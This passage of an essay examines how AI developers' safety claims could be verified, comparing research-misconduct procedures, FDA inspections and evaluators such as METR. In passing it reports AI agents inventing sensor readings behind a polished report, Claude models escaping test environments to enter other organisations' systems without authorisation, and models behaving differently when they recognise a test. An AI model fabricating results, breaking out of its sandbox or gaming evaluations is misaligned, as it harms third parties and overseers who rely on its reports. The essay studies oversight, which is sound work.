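When outsiders cannot repeat a test, the closest thing to Carlisle's spreadsheets is the full set of transcripts and logs, with the time, settings and score of every attempt. A reader could use them to tell whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the knowledge, because it refused or because a tool crashed. A table of results would count all three as failures. The reader could also check for omitted or double-counted attempts, and for mistakes in the scoring code like those Chaudhary described. In Yang and colleagues' tests of AI agents, the maintenance report for the industrial machines looked professional, and only the log and the empty file showed that the readings were invented.

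A company could edit its logs, and a language model can write a convincing fake transcript in seconds, so reviewers need to know who has held the records and since when. Large evaluations also produce far more text than anyone can read, so reviewers would have to sample it or search it with software. Transcripts of dangerous tests can contain dangerous information, so outside evaluators would often have to read them inside the company rather than publish them.

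A request for records can improve a report before anyone has studied them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient data from 68 submitted trials. Most manuscripts had not mentioned whether the data were available, but 59 of the 68 groups supplied them. Six groups reported that they had found errors in their own papers and wanted to correct them, though the journal had not yet told any of the groups that something was wrong.

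## The burden and standard of proof

An investigator who finds an anomaly must decide whether the evidence supports a finding of misconduct. The *standard of proof* is how sure she must be to make that finding. The *burden of proof* determines who has to convince her, and therefore who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

American courts use three main standards of proof. *Preponderance of the evidence*, the usual one in civil cases, requires a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 per cent. *Clear and convincing evidence* requires the claim to be highly probable. Courts use it when something especially important is at stake in a civil case, such as a parent's right to keep a child. *Proof beyond reasonable doubt*, the criminal standard, requires jurors to be firmly convinced of guilt. Courts don't define the two higher standards as percentages, but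 lawyers often illustrate them with figures of about 75 and 95 per cent.

The US government chose preponderance of the evidence as the standard for research misconduct, although some people wanted clear and convincing evidence because a finding can end a career. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replied in its *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000) that the public has even more at stake than the accused, and that the government already used preponderance in most civil fraud cases and in debarment. A university may apply a higher standard in its own disciplinary proceedings, but it must use the federal standard for the findings it reports to the funding agency. In principle, it could clear a researcher under its own policy and still report a finding against her to the Office of Research Integrity.

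### Who has to prove what

Section 93.105 of the misconduct rule, in *Title 42* of the government's online regulations (the eCFR), puts the burden of proving misconduct on the institution or HHS. But the respondent must prove any *affirmative defence*, meaning a further fact that would clear her even if the accusation were otherwise correct, and anything that might reduce her penalty.

ORI's *Question and Answers* on the 2005 rule treats honest error as an affirmative defence, so the respondent has to prove it. The current rule does not say whether it is one. But under both versions, the committee must weigh credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the institution has proved its case, and this makes the respondent's burden much lighter. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that the respondent swapped two images on purpose and that she innocently picked the wrong file.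 She has not proved honest error, but the institution has not proved that she acted with the required mental state either, so the committee cannot make a finding of misconduct.

Missing records can count against a respondent. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*, meaning that a document someone destroys or withholds would probably have hurt her case. Under section 93.105, destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the institution proves that the respondent did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Withholding records is evidence if she claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Neither settles the case by itself, and the committee weighs this evidence with everything else.

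Under the broader 2005 rule, a committee could also count a researcher's failure to keep records against her if she had the chance to keep them and the failure departed significantly from accepted practice. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*, reads the 2024 change as shifting attention from whether the data are available to what the respondent did. Oddly, a researcher who admits having notebooks and refuses to share them may now be worse off than one who never kept any. But HHS left committees free to draw adverse inferences in other situations, so they can still respond when records are suspiciously missing.

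### The Imanishi-Kari appeal

ORI's best-known failure to meet its burden was its case against Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1986 she, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others reported in the journal *Cell* that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies the mice made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, then found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into O'Toole's concerns and found no misconduct. A panel of scientists appointed by NIH found errors that needed correcting, but no fraud.

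John Dingell's House subcommittee asked the Secret Service, whose laboratory examines forged documents, to test Imanishi-Kari's notebooks, and NIH reopened the case. In October 1994 ORI concluded that she had deliberately fabricated and falsified data, and HHS proposed to debar her for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed to HHS's Departmental Appeals Board. A panel of two board members and an independent virologist held 28 days of hearings and reviewed more than 70 original notebooks. The panel considered the evidence afresh instead of asking whether ORI's conclusions had been reasonable, and Imanishi-Kari could cross-examine the witnesses against her for the first time. *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) explains why the panel decided that ORI had not proved any of its charges.

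ORI's statisticians had argued that some figures in one notebook did not look like real measurements. The panel answered that ORI had not established what real measurements from these experiments should look like, and that the data it used for comparison were too different. One of ORI's own experts testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone. The Secret Service had compared inks and printed tapes from laboratory counters to judge when Imanishi-Kari produced certain pages. Its examiners assumed she had filled the notebook in order as she worked, but she had put it together later from loose data.

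The panel also struggled to see what she would have gained by cheating. The paper used none of the data that ORI had analysed statistically, and many of the disputed pages contained confusing results that did not support its conclusions. She had hired O'Toole to extend the work and given her access to a notebook with much of the problematic data.

ORI argued that Imanishi-Kari, unlike ORI, knew what she had done, so the panel should disregard her later explanations as self-serving. The panel refused, because an innocent scientist might have no idea why a measurement from years earlier looked odd. It pointed out that the Secret Service's own worksheets were often too incomplete for another analyst to check, even though the examiners knew they were preparing for litigation. The panel wrote that ORI needed "less equivocal and more independently decisive evidence".

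ORI rarely lost in this way. According to the *ORI Annual Report 1996*, 68 of its 74 misconduct findings (92 per cent) between 1992 and 1996 became final. But the defeats were in prominent cases. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) lists two other findings that the board overturned, both in 1993. ORI dropped its charges against the AIDS researcher Robert Gallo that year, after the board began requiring proof of intent.

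Goodman reported in *Multiple Investigations* that, after the Imanishi-Kari decision, people involved in the case called for an overhaul of the system. HHS had begun a review of its procedures in 1996, and in 1999 it ended ORI's power to investigate. Universities continued to investigate their own researchers, the department's inspector general took over any federal investigations, and ORI was left with oversight and education. The appeal was probably only one reason for the change, since a federal commission had already recommended reforms in 1995.

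Imanishi-Kari won largely by challenging ORI's experts in person, a defence that respondents today could not repeat. Under the 2024 rule, they have no right to add evidence on appeal or to demand documents from ORI, so they have to get any criticisms of ORI's experts into the file before they appeal. HHS had proposed a limited hearing for genuine disputes of fact, but dropped the idea after a commenter suggested that the earlier stages gave respondents enough protection.

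### How much a suspicious pattern proves

Evidence that looks strong may barely meet even the lowest of the three standards. Suppose that 5 per cent of safety reports contain a manipulated result, and that a certain pattern, such as a run of scores just below a danger threshold, is 20 times likelier in those reports than in honest ones. (Both figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.) Bayes' rule gives the odds of manipulation once an investigator has seen the pattern:

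odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of manipulation beforehand are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the pattern is 20 times more likely under manipulation than without it, the odds become 20 to 19. That is a probability of 20/39, or about 51 per cent, which just passes the preponderance standard. To reach 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, the pattern would have to be 3 × 19 = 57 times more likely under manipulation. To reach 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, it would have to be 19 × 19 = 361 times more likely.

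If 50 of 1,000 reports contain a manipulated result, and the pattern appears in 40 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the 950 honest reports, an investigator will find it in 20 manipulated reports and 19 honest ones. Almost half of the reports with the pattern are therefore honest.

The probability of manipulation depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1 per cent of reports contain a manipulated result, the same pattern raises the probability to 17 per cent. The investigator also has to consider how many patterns she looked for. If she looked for many, she may well find one by chance, as a drug company might find an apparent effect when it measures 20 outcomes.

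Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent, because clues that share an assumption can all be wrong together. If three independent clues are each 3 times as likely with manipulation as without it, all three together are 27 times as likely. In the Imanishi-Kari case, one of the Secret Service's examiners said that no single test might have persuaded him, but that the results all pointed the same way. The panel was unconvinced, partly because the examiners' conclusions depended on the same mistaken belief about how she had compiled the notebook.

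The 51 per cent is also only the probability that *someone* manipulated the result. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it was the respondent and that she had the required mental state, if someone did manipulate it. The probability that she committed misconduct is then about 41 per cent, and the accusation fails.

### Deception and unsupported claims

People deciding whether to rely on a result usually care more about whether the evidence supports it than about whether anyone deceived them. These two questions can have different answers. The panel that cleared Imanishi-Kari also called the *Cell* paper "rife with errors of all sorts", including some that nobody had pointed out in ten years of scrutiny. In the Duke case, the university ended its cancer trials about five years before ORI made a finding against Anil Potti. It would have been indefensible to keep treating patients on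 the basis of those predictions until someone had established who was to blame.

The burden of proof should differ as well. An accuser should have to prove deception, because a mistaken finding can ruin an innocent person who has no way to clear herself. A developer that relies on a safety claim to release a model asks other people to accept a risk, so it should have to justify the claim. Regulators in other industries already require this. A drug company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after a public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

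A safety case for an AI model puts the burden of proof on the developer in the same way. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 100 attempts at a dangerous laboratory task, but the logs of 40 attempts are missing. A server crash could explain the gap, so a misconduct committee should not infer fraud from it. A reviewer of the safety case can still refuse to accept the claim, because she can confirm only 60 attempts. The developer can fix the problem by rerunning the other 40, without anyone having to find out what happened to the logs.

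Under the federal rule, eCFR section 93.106, a university must limit who learns the respondent's name while a case is open, but it can acknowledge that published data may be unreliable.

### When to act on a doubt

A reviewer who doubts a safety claim may want the developer to delay a release. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous despite the developer's claim. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm (delaying a safe model) and *M* the harm from a miss (releasing a dangerous one).

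If the developer delays, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it goes ahead, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Delay is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which happens when *p* exceeds

*p\** = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold *p\** is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A reviewer who sees a 2 per cent chance of danger should therefore ask for a delay. But an investigator who found people guilty whenever she saw a 2 per cent chance of deception would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

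| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold *p\** | Comparable legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 1/3 | 75% | Clear and convincing |
| Equal | 50% | Preponderance |
| 9 times | 10% | None |
| 99 times | 1% | None |

The preponderance standard treats blaming an innocent scientist and clearing a guilty one as equally bad. The Office of Science and Technology Policy argued that the public has more at stake than the accused. Taken literally, that argument would justify blaming scientists even when the probability of guilt is below 50 per cent. It better supports correcting papers and pausing trials quickly, which protects the public without requiring a finding against anyone.

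False accusations can harm researchers even when they fail. The *ORI Newsletter* (1996) describes a survey of researchers whose cases had ended without a finding of misconduct. Half of those approached replied, 54 in all. Of these, 60 per cent reported at least one bad consequence, and 17 per cent had lost a job, a promotion or a pay rise. Nearly all were still doing research. Baltimore resigned under pressure as president of Rockefeller University during the Imanishi-Kari affair, although MIT News points out that nobody had accused him of wrongdoing.

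The earlier example shows how the same evidence can justify precaution more easily than blame. Suppose that one in ten manipulated results hides a real danger and that honest tests miss none. Before the reviewer sees the suspicious pattern, the chance of a hidden danger is 0.5 per cent, below the 1 per cent threshold. Afterwards, the chance is about 5 per cent, well above the threshold. A misconduct committee looking at the same pattern could put the chance of manipulation at only 51 per cent, and would have no evidence about who was responsible.

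The threshold also depends on what the reviewer wants the developer to do. If a week's delay causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. If each further week adds the same loss, a year's delay causes a loss of 52 units and the threshold rises to 52/151, or about 34 per cent. A small doubt can therefore justify a week of extra testing without justifying a year's ban. The formula also assumes that delay prevents the harm completely. If it works only half the time, the threshold for a week's delay doubles to about 2 per cent.

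### Should developers have to prove safety?

The argument for putting the burden on developers has four premises: they hold the evidence, they create the risk and profit from it, a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, and they can meet the burden.

Developers hold most of the evidence, which is a good reason to make them produce it. That alone doesn't justify ruling against them whenever a doubt remains, because someone can have all the records and still be unable to explain them. Imanishi-Kari had her notebooks but could not explain every oddity in them. A company is better placed to explain its records than she was, because it can log its tests automatically and reviewers can question its staff within weeks.

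Developers also choose to create the risk and earn money from it, while most of the people exposed to it have no say. This seems the strongest moral reason for making developers justify their claims. However, the public also benefits from new models. If a delay holds back a useful medical tool, patients lose as well as the company, so *F* has to include both losses.

The premise about how harmful each mistake is holds for only some claims. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, a miss could easily be more than 99 times worse than a false alarm. If a company overstates a coding score, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful. So the argument supports a heavy burden for claims about severe harms, and a much lighter one for most of the other claims in a system card.

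Critics most often attack the last premise, arguing that no developer can prove a negative. No number of failed attempts shows that a model can never help build a weapon. But a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptably low in a stated setting, and tests can support that claim. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in a row, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of failing all 300 attempts.

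The qualifier "under those conditions" is a problem because a malicious user may have better tools than the testers, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The developer therefore has to argue that its tests resemble real use, and sometimes nobody will be able to do so convincingly. In those cases the reversed burden amounts to a ban, and its supporters should say so. They can argue that the public has no good reason to accept a severe risk that nobody can show to be low.

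Low thresholds are also easy to abuse. Almost anyone can claim to see a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and an official could use that claim to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. She could also lower the threshold by exaggerating the harm. Claiming that a miss is 999 times worse than a false alarm, for example, would lower it to 0.1 per cent. A regulator can limit this abuse by deciding in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and applying the same ratios to every developer. It can also require officials to name the evidence that would resolve their doubt, end each delay automatically unless they justify renewing it, and let the company appeal to someone else. These rules would make a pretext easier to spot, though they would not stop a determined official.

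Harsh treatment of missing logs creates a different problem. If a company's records can be used against it, its lawyers may advise it to keep fewer. If it loses the case whenever it withholds a record, it may have to reveal dangerous biological details or customers' private conversations. The 2024 misconduct rule is a useful model for assigning blame, because it focuses on respondents who destroy records after an accusation or refuse to hand over records they claim to have. But it is a poor model for judging reliability, because a developer that keeps no logs has no evidence to offer, whatever its reasons.

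Separate procedures for reliability and blame would deal with most of this. In a reliability review, the developer would simply get no credit for a missing log, so keeping fewer logs would make its claims harder to support. A developer with a legitimate secret could show the log to a reviewer in confidence, or run a different test that it can disclose. The reviewer could ask for more testing or stronger safeguards without blaming anyone. Different people would handle an accusation that someone faked a result, and they would need proof by at least a preponderance of the evidence.

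Developers will still hesitate to answer a reviewer's questions frankly if an accuser can later use their answers. The US National Transportation Safety Board faces the same problem when it investigates air crashes to help airlines and manufacturers prevent more of them. Federal law bars people who sue over a crash from using the board's conclusions as evidence, although they can use the facts its staff gathered. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule that lets misconduct investigators obtain the original logs but bars them from treating a reviewer's verdict that a claim was unsupported as proof that anyone lied.

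## Who investigates, and what records they can see

People who review a safety claim, or an accusation that someone faked one, can judge only the records available to them. In science, the researcher's own university usually investigates. A few countries use a national board instead, and drug regulators can send inspectors to look at companies' original data. So far, AI developers have mostly invited outside evaluators and agreed with them on what the evaluators may see and publish.

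### Universities that investigate themselves

Unlike outsiders, a university controls the computers, employs most of the witnesses, and has scientists nearby who know what real data in the field look like. Harvard could copy Francesca Gino's laptop at the start of its investigation, whereas the bloggers who first questioned her work had to rely largely on published files. ORI oversees more than 6,000 institutions, so it could hardly do these investigations itself.

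If the university finds misconduct, it may also have to repay grants, retract well-known papers and lose a professor who brings in millions. These risks may help explain why Harvard was slow to act against John Darsee. The university's self-interest can also harm the accused. Once newspapers have the story, a quick finding against a junior researcher may do the university less harm than a long inquiry into the head of the laboratory.

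Stanford faced an extreme version of this conflict in 2022, when its student newspaper reported concerns about images in papers co-written by its president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne. The trustees oversaw the review, and one of them left the review committee after the newspaper revealed that his investment firm had a stake of about $18 million in a company Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. The trustees brought in a former federal judge and five outside scientists. In July 2023 the scientists reported that people in his laboratories had manipulated data. They found no evidence that he had done so or known about it, but they faulted him for failing to correct some of the papers, and he resigned as president. The scientists' reputations made the report credible, even though the trustees had commissioned it.

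Federal review partly corrects for this, but it works best when the university has already taken the allegation seriously. If a university drops a case before the investigation stage, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) may never have a reason to ask for the university's notes.

Universities also investigate slowly. In South Korea, 49 of 83 cases since 2021 (59 per cent) reportedly missed their deadline. Some delay is unavoidable, because the investigators are often professors with other work to do and a respondent needs time to answer properly. Delay would matter more in AI, because a US case can take 300 days even if everyone meets the deadlines, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks apart.

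An investigator with a conflict of interest can still reach the right conclusion. The universities that first investigated Thereza Imanishi-Kari cleared her, as the appeals panel later did, but outsiders had little reason to trust the universities at the time.

### Sweden's national board

Sweden left misconduct cases to its universities until the Macchiarini affair. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, hired the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients at the neighbouring university hospital plastic windpipes seeded with their own stem cells. He and his colleagues published encouraging accounts of the results, but all three patients later died.

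In 2014 four doctors at the hospital complained that the papers did not match the patients' medical records. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala, to investigate, and in May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Macchiarini denied it and sent in more material. That August the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, rejected Gerdin's conclusion and cleared Macchiarini.

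Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the operations in January 2016. Hamsten resigned within weeks, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018 the institute reversed its earlier decision and found misconduct. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients, a charge he had denied.

Karolinska appointed an outside expert and gave him access to the records, as reformers often ask institutions to do. But it kept the final decision for itself, so his independence did little good.

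Since January 2020, Swedish law has required universities to send every suspected case of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism to the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct. The board, rather than the university, now decides whether the researcher is guilty. A judge chairs it, and the other members are researchers. The university must supply the documents the board asks for. A researcher found guilty can appeal to an administrative court. The university decides on any punishment and still handles lesser breaches of good practice. The board receives a few dozen cases a year and clears most of the researchers it judges.

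A single board can treat similar cases alike, and it has no prominent researchers of its own to protect. But it still depends on records the university and the researcher kept, and in a small country its members may know the people they judge.

Denmark set up the first of these national bodies in 1992. Its current board has judged misconduct cases since 2017, while institutions handle questionable research practices. The Dutch national body, LOWI, has a weaker role. The university investigates first, and a complainant or respondent who disagrees with the result can ask LOWI for a second opinion, which the university doesn't have to follow.

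### The FDA's inspectors

The FDA can go further than any of these bodies because it can compare a company's trial results with the *source data*, the original records of what was observed. Suppose a company reports that a patient's blood pressure was 128 in the eighth week of a trial. An FDA inspector can visit the hospital and check the patient's chart, which might show that the patient missed that appointment and no reading was taken.

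Doctors who run trials of new drugs must keep these records and let the FDA read and copy them. If a doctor refuses, the agency can bar them from future trials, and a company that wants to sell the drug needs the FDA's approval. Inspectors do not have to suspect wrongdoing to visit a hospital, and they often visit because an application depends heavily on that hospital's patients.

The FDA also has a procedure for companies whose data it no longer trusts. In the late 1980s investigators discovered that generic drug makers had bribed FDA reviewers and cheated on tests. One company, Vitarine, had submitted results from a brand-name drug as if they came from its own copy. The FDA responded in 1991 with what it now calls the *Application Integrity Policy*. If the agency finds that a company has made untrue statements that cast doubt on its data, it can stop reviewing the company's applications.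 The company must then identify the people responsible, have outside experts audit its data, and submit a plan to prevent a repeat. The FDA resumes its review only when satisfied that the data are reliable.

In February 2009 the FDA applied the policy to a factory in northern India that belonged to Ranbaxy, a large maker of generic drugs. The agency said the factory had falsified data in its applications, but that it had no evidence of harm from Ranbaxy's drugs already on the market. Under the policy, the FDA could stop reviewing the applications without first showing that any patient had been harmed.

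Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in 2013, and the company agreed to pay a total of $500 million. Some of the charges concerned *stability tests*, which show how long a drug lasts. A manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and tests them after, say, three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and had reported false dates to the FDA. It had also stored samples in a refrigerator before testing them, without saying so. A chemist could not have learned this from the reported results alone, since the measurements may have been real. Someone had to find out when the laboratory ran each test and where it had kept the samples.

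The HHS inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1 per cent of clinical trial sites in the previous few years. Doctors who read about a trial may also never learn what the inspectors found. In 2015 the journalist Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including false information in 22 of them. Only 3 of the 78 articles about these trials mentioned the problems. The FDA had blacked out key details, such as the name of the drug, in some of the documents Seife used.

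### The closest precedent for AI developers

An AI developer is more like the drug maker Ranbaxy than like a university professor, because it is a private company that pays for its own tests, earns money if they come out well and keeps the original records. The FDA can withhold approval of a drug because the data are unreliable, without proving that anyone lied.

The comparison between AI tests and drug trials is imperfect because drug regulators and companies broadly agree on how to run a trial, whereas nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control. A developer can also change a model every few weeks, while a drug stays the same after approval. In drug trials, hospitals hold the patients' charts, so a company would usually need a doctor's help to invent results. But an AI developer keeps its logs on its own servers, as Ranbaxy kept its stability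 records in its own laboratories, which is a reason to inspect AI tests more closely than drug trials.

The largest difference is legal. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, but an AI developer needs no comparable licence to release a model, so it can turn an inspector away and still release the model.

Misconduct bodies can't investigate safety tests that AI companies pay for themselves, because these bodies get their authority from public money, laws about public institutions, or membership. ORI covers only work connected to Public Health Service money, and the National Science Foundation's inspector general covers that agency's own grants. Sweden's law applies mainly to universities and public bodies, and LOWI covers the institutions that have joined it. If an AI company took a federal research grant, the funder's rules could cover that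 project, but not the tests the company funded itself.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving customers. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the FDA model because it lets the AI Office ask developers of general-purpose models for documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. Neither the FTC nor the Act requires an inspection before every release.

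### Access by agreement

In the United States, developers have voluntarily promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

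The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a run of AI safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

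Two weeks later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the private material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

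EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information defined in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so this limit on redactions depends partly on its good faith.

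OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Having four assessors makes the company less likely to settle on one friendly reviewer, though narrow scopes could still leave important questions unexamined.

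Anthropic has compared METR's role with that of resident examiners, officials who work inside large banks. METR has less power than these examiners, who have a legal right to a bank's records and whom the bank can neither choose nor remove. But METR publishes its reports, while the examiners' reports are normally confidential.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's first large report under close access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

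Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, only a little more than the 961 that HHS allows for an average misconduct case. A misconduct case often concerns a handful of papers, whereas METR had to assess research across a large company.

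METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

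The evidence METR found most informative was elsewhere, and Anthropic redacted most of it. The terms for this assessment let the company remove any non-public information. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated its overall conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

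Anthropic's reason for withholding this information deserves some weight. If the report showed how the company had sped up its research, competitors could copy the method, which many people who worry about AI would consider harmful. But the same reason applies to almost any useful information about the subject, and Anthropic also profits from the secrecy.

Redactions can keep specific information from public readers. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence matches the central estimate but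 doesn't show how close it was to two. METR read the private version and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, as its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains.

Redaction can work better when the evaluator also reviews what was removed. METR (2025) compared the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely only on the company's account of what it left out.

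Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but a drug company cannot cancel part of an FDA inspection once it has begun.

### An incident found while gathering records

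A company may find incidents it had missed when it prepares its records for an outsider. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident, which surfaced later while staff were assembling records for METR. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts.

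The second search was about 3,400 times as large as the first. If the first had been a random sample of the transcripts in the second, it would have had about a 1 in 3,400 chance of including any particular one. A company can improve those odds by searching where it expects trouble, but it may then miss kinds of incidents it did not expect. A company's statement that it found three incidents, or none, therefore means little unless the company also says how many transcripts it searched and how it chose them.

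One incident cannot prove that outside scrutiny makes companies search better, and Anthropic might have found the problem anyway. In a similar case, though, requests for patient data by the journal *Anaesthesia* led some researchers to report their own errors.

### How independent is METR?

The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR cannot do the job at all, and makes several separate charges in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges wrote the essay in September, after Amodei had promised to embed evaluators but before Anthropic published its terms.

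METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free *tokens*, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's most recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant this money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

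The essay also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company with thousands, and that Anthropic can remove it at any time.

METR has partly addressed some of these concerns. It took no payment for the November assessment and used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. According to its website, METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it does not depend on one company for all its access. It has published unwelcome conclusions, including criticism of Anthropic's February risk report.

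Companies pay their financial auditors, but Anthropic does not pay METR, so the comparison with accountants is less damaging than it looks. The personal ties are a real problem, but METR could reduce it with strict rules on who works on which company. The small staff is harder to fix quickly, though six people can investigate a few important questions well, as long as nobody assumes they have checked everything.

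Gyges lists revocable access last, as the least of the objections, but it seems the most serious because METR cannot fix it alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position may soften some sentences without lying. Only a law, or a contract that the developer cannot easily end, would remove this pressure.

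### Evidence or judgment

Even a fully independent evaluator could be wrong, and readers couldn't detect the error if they saw only a verdict. Ajeya Cotra raised this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the redacted report appeared. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that it is too early to talk about auditing and verification, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute and the methods for testing them are immature. She would rather have outside investigators gather evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

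Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning. Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn what their competitors do about safety, which they find socially and legally difficult to discuss in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from faster progress, could help set standards. Other experts could see which evaluators do careful work, making it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

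Cotra accepts that no report can meet this ideal completely. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and published its methods but not its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the November report on research acceleration can't do this, because most of the best evidence is missing.

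Mowshowitz's commentary on that report is more forgiving of the redactions. He would have preferred fewer but accepts them if the report would not have been released without them. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That would at least let people whom Anthropic did not choose see the redacted evidence, although few members of Congress could assess it without expert help.

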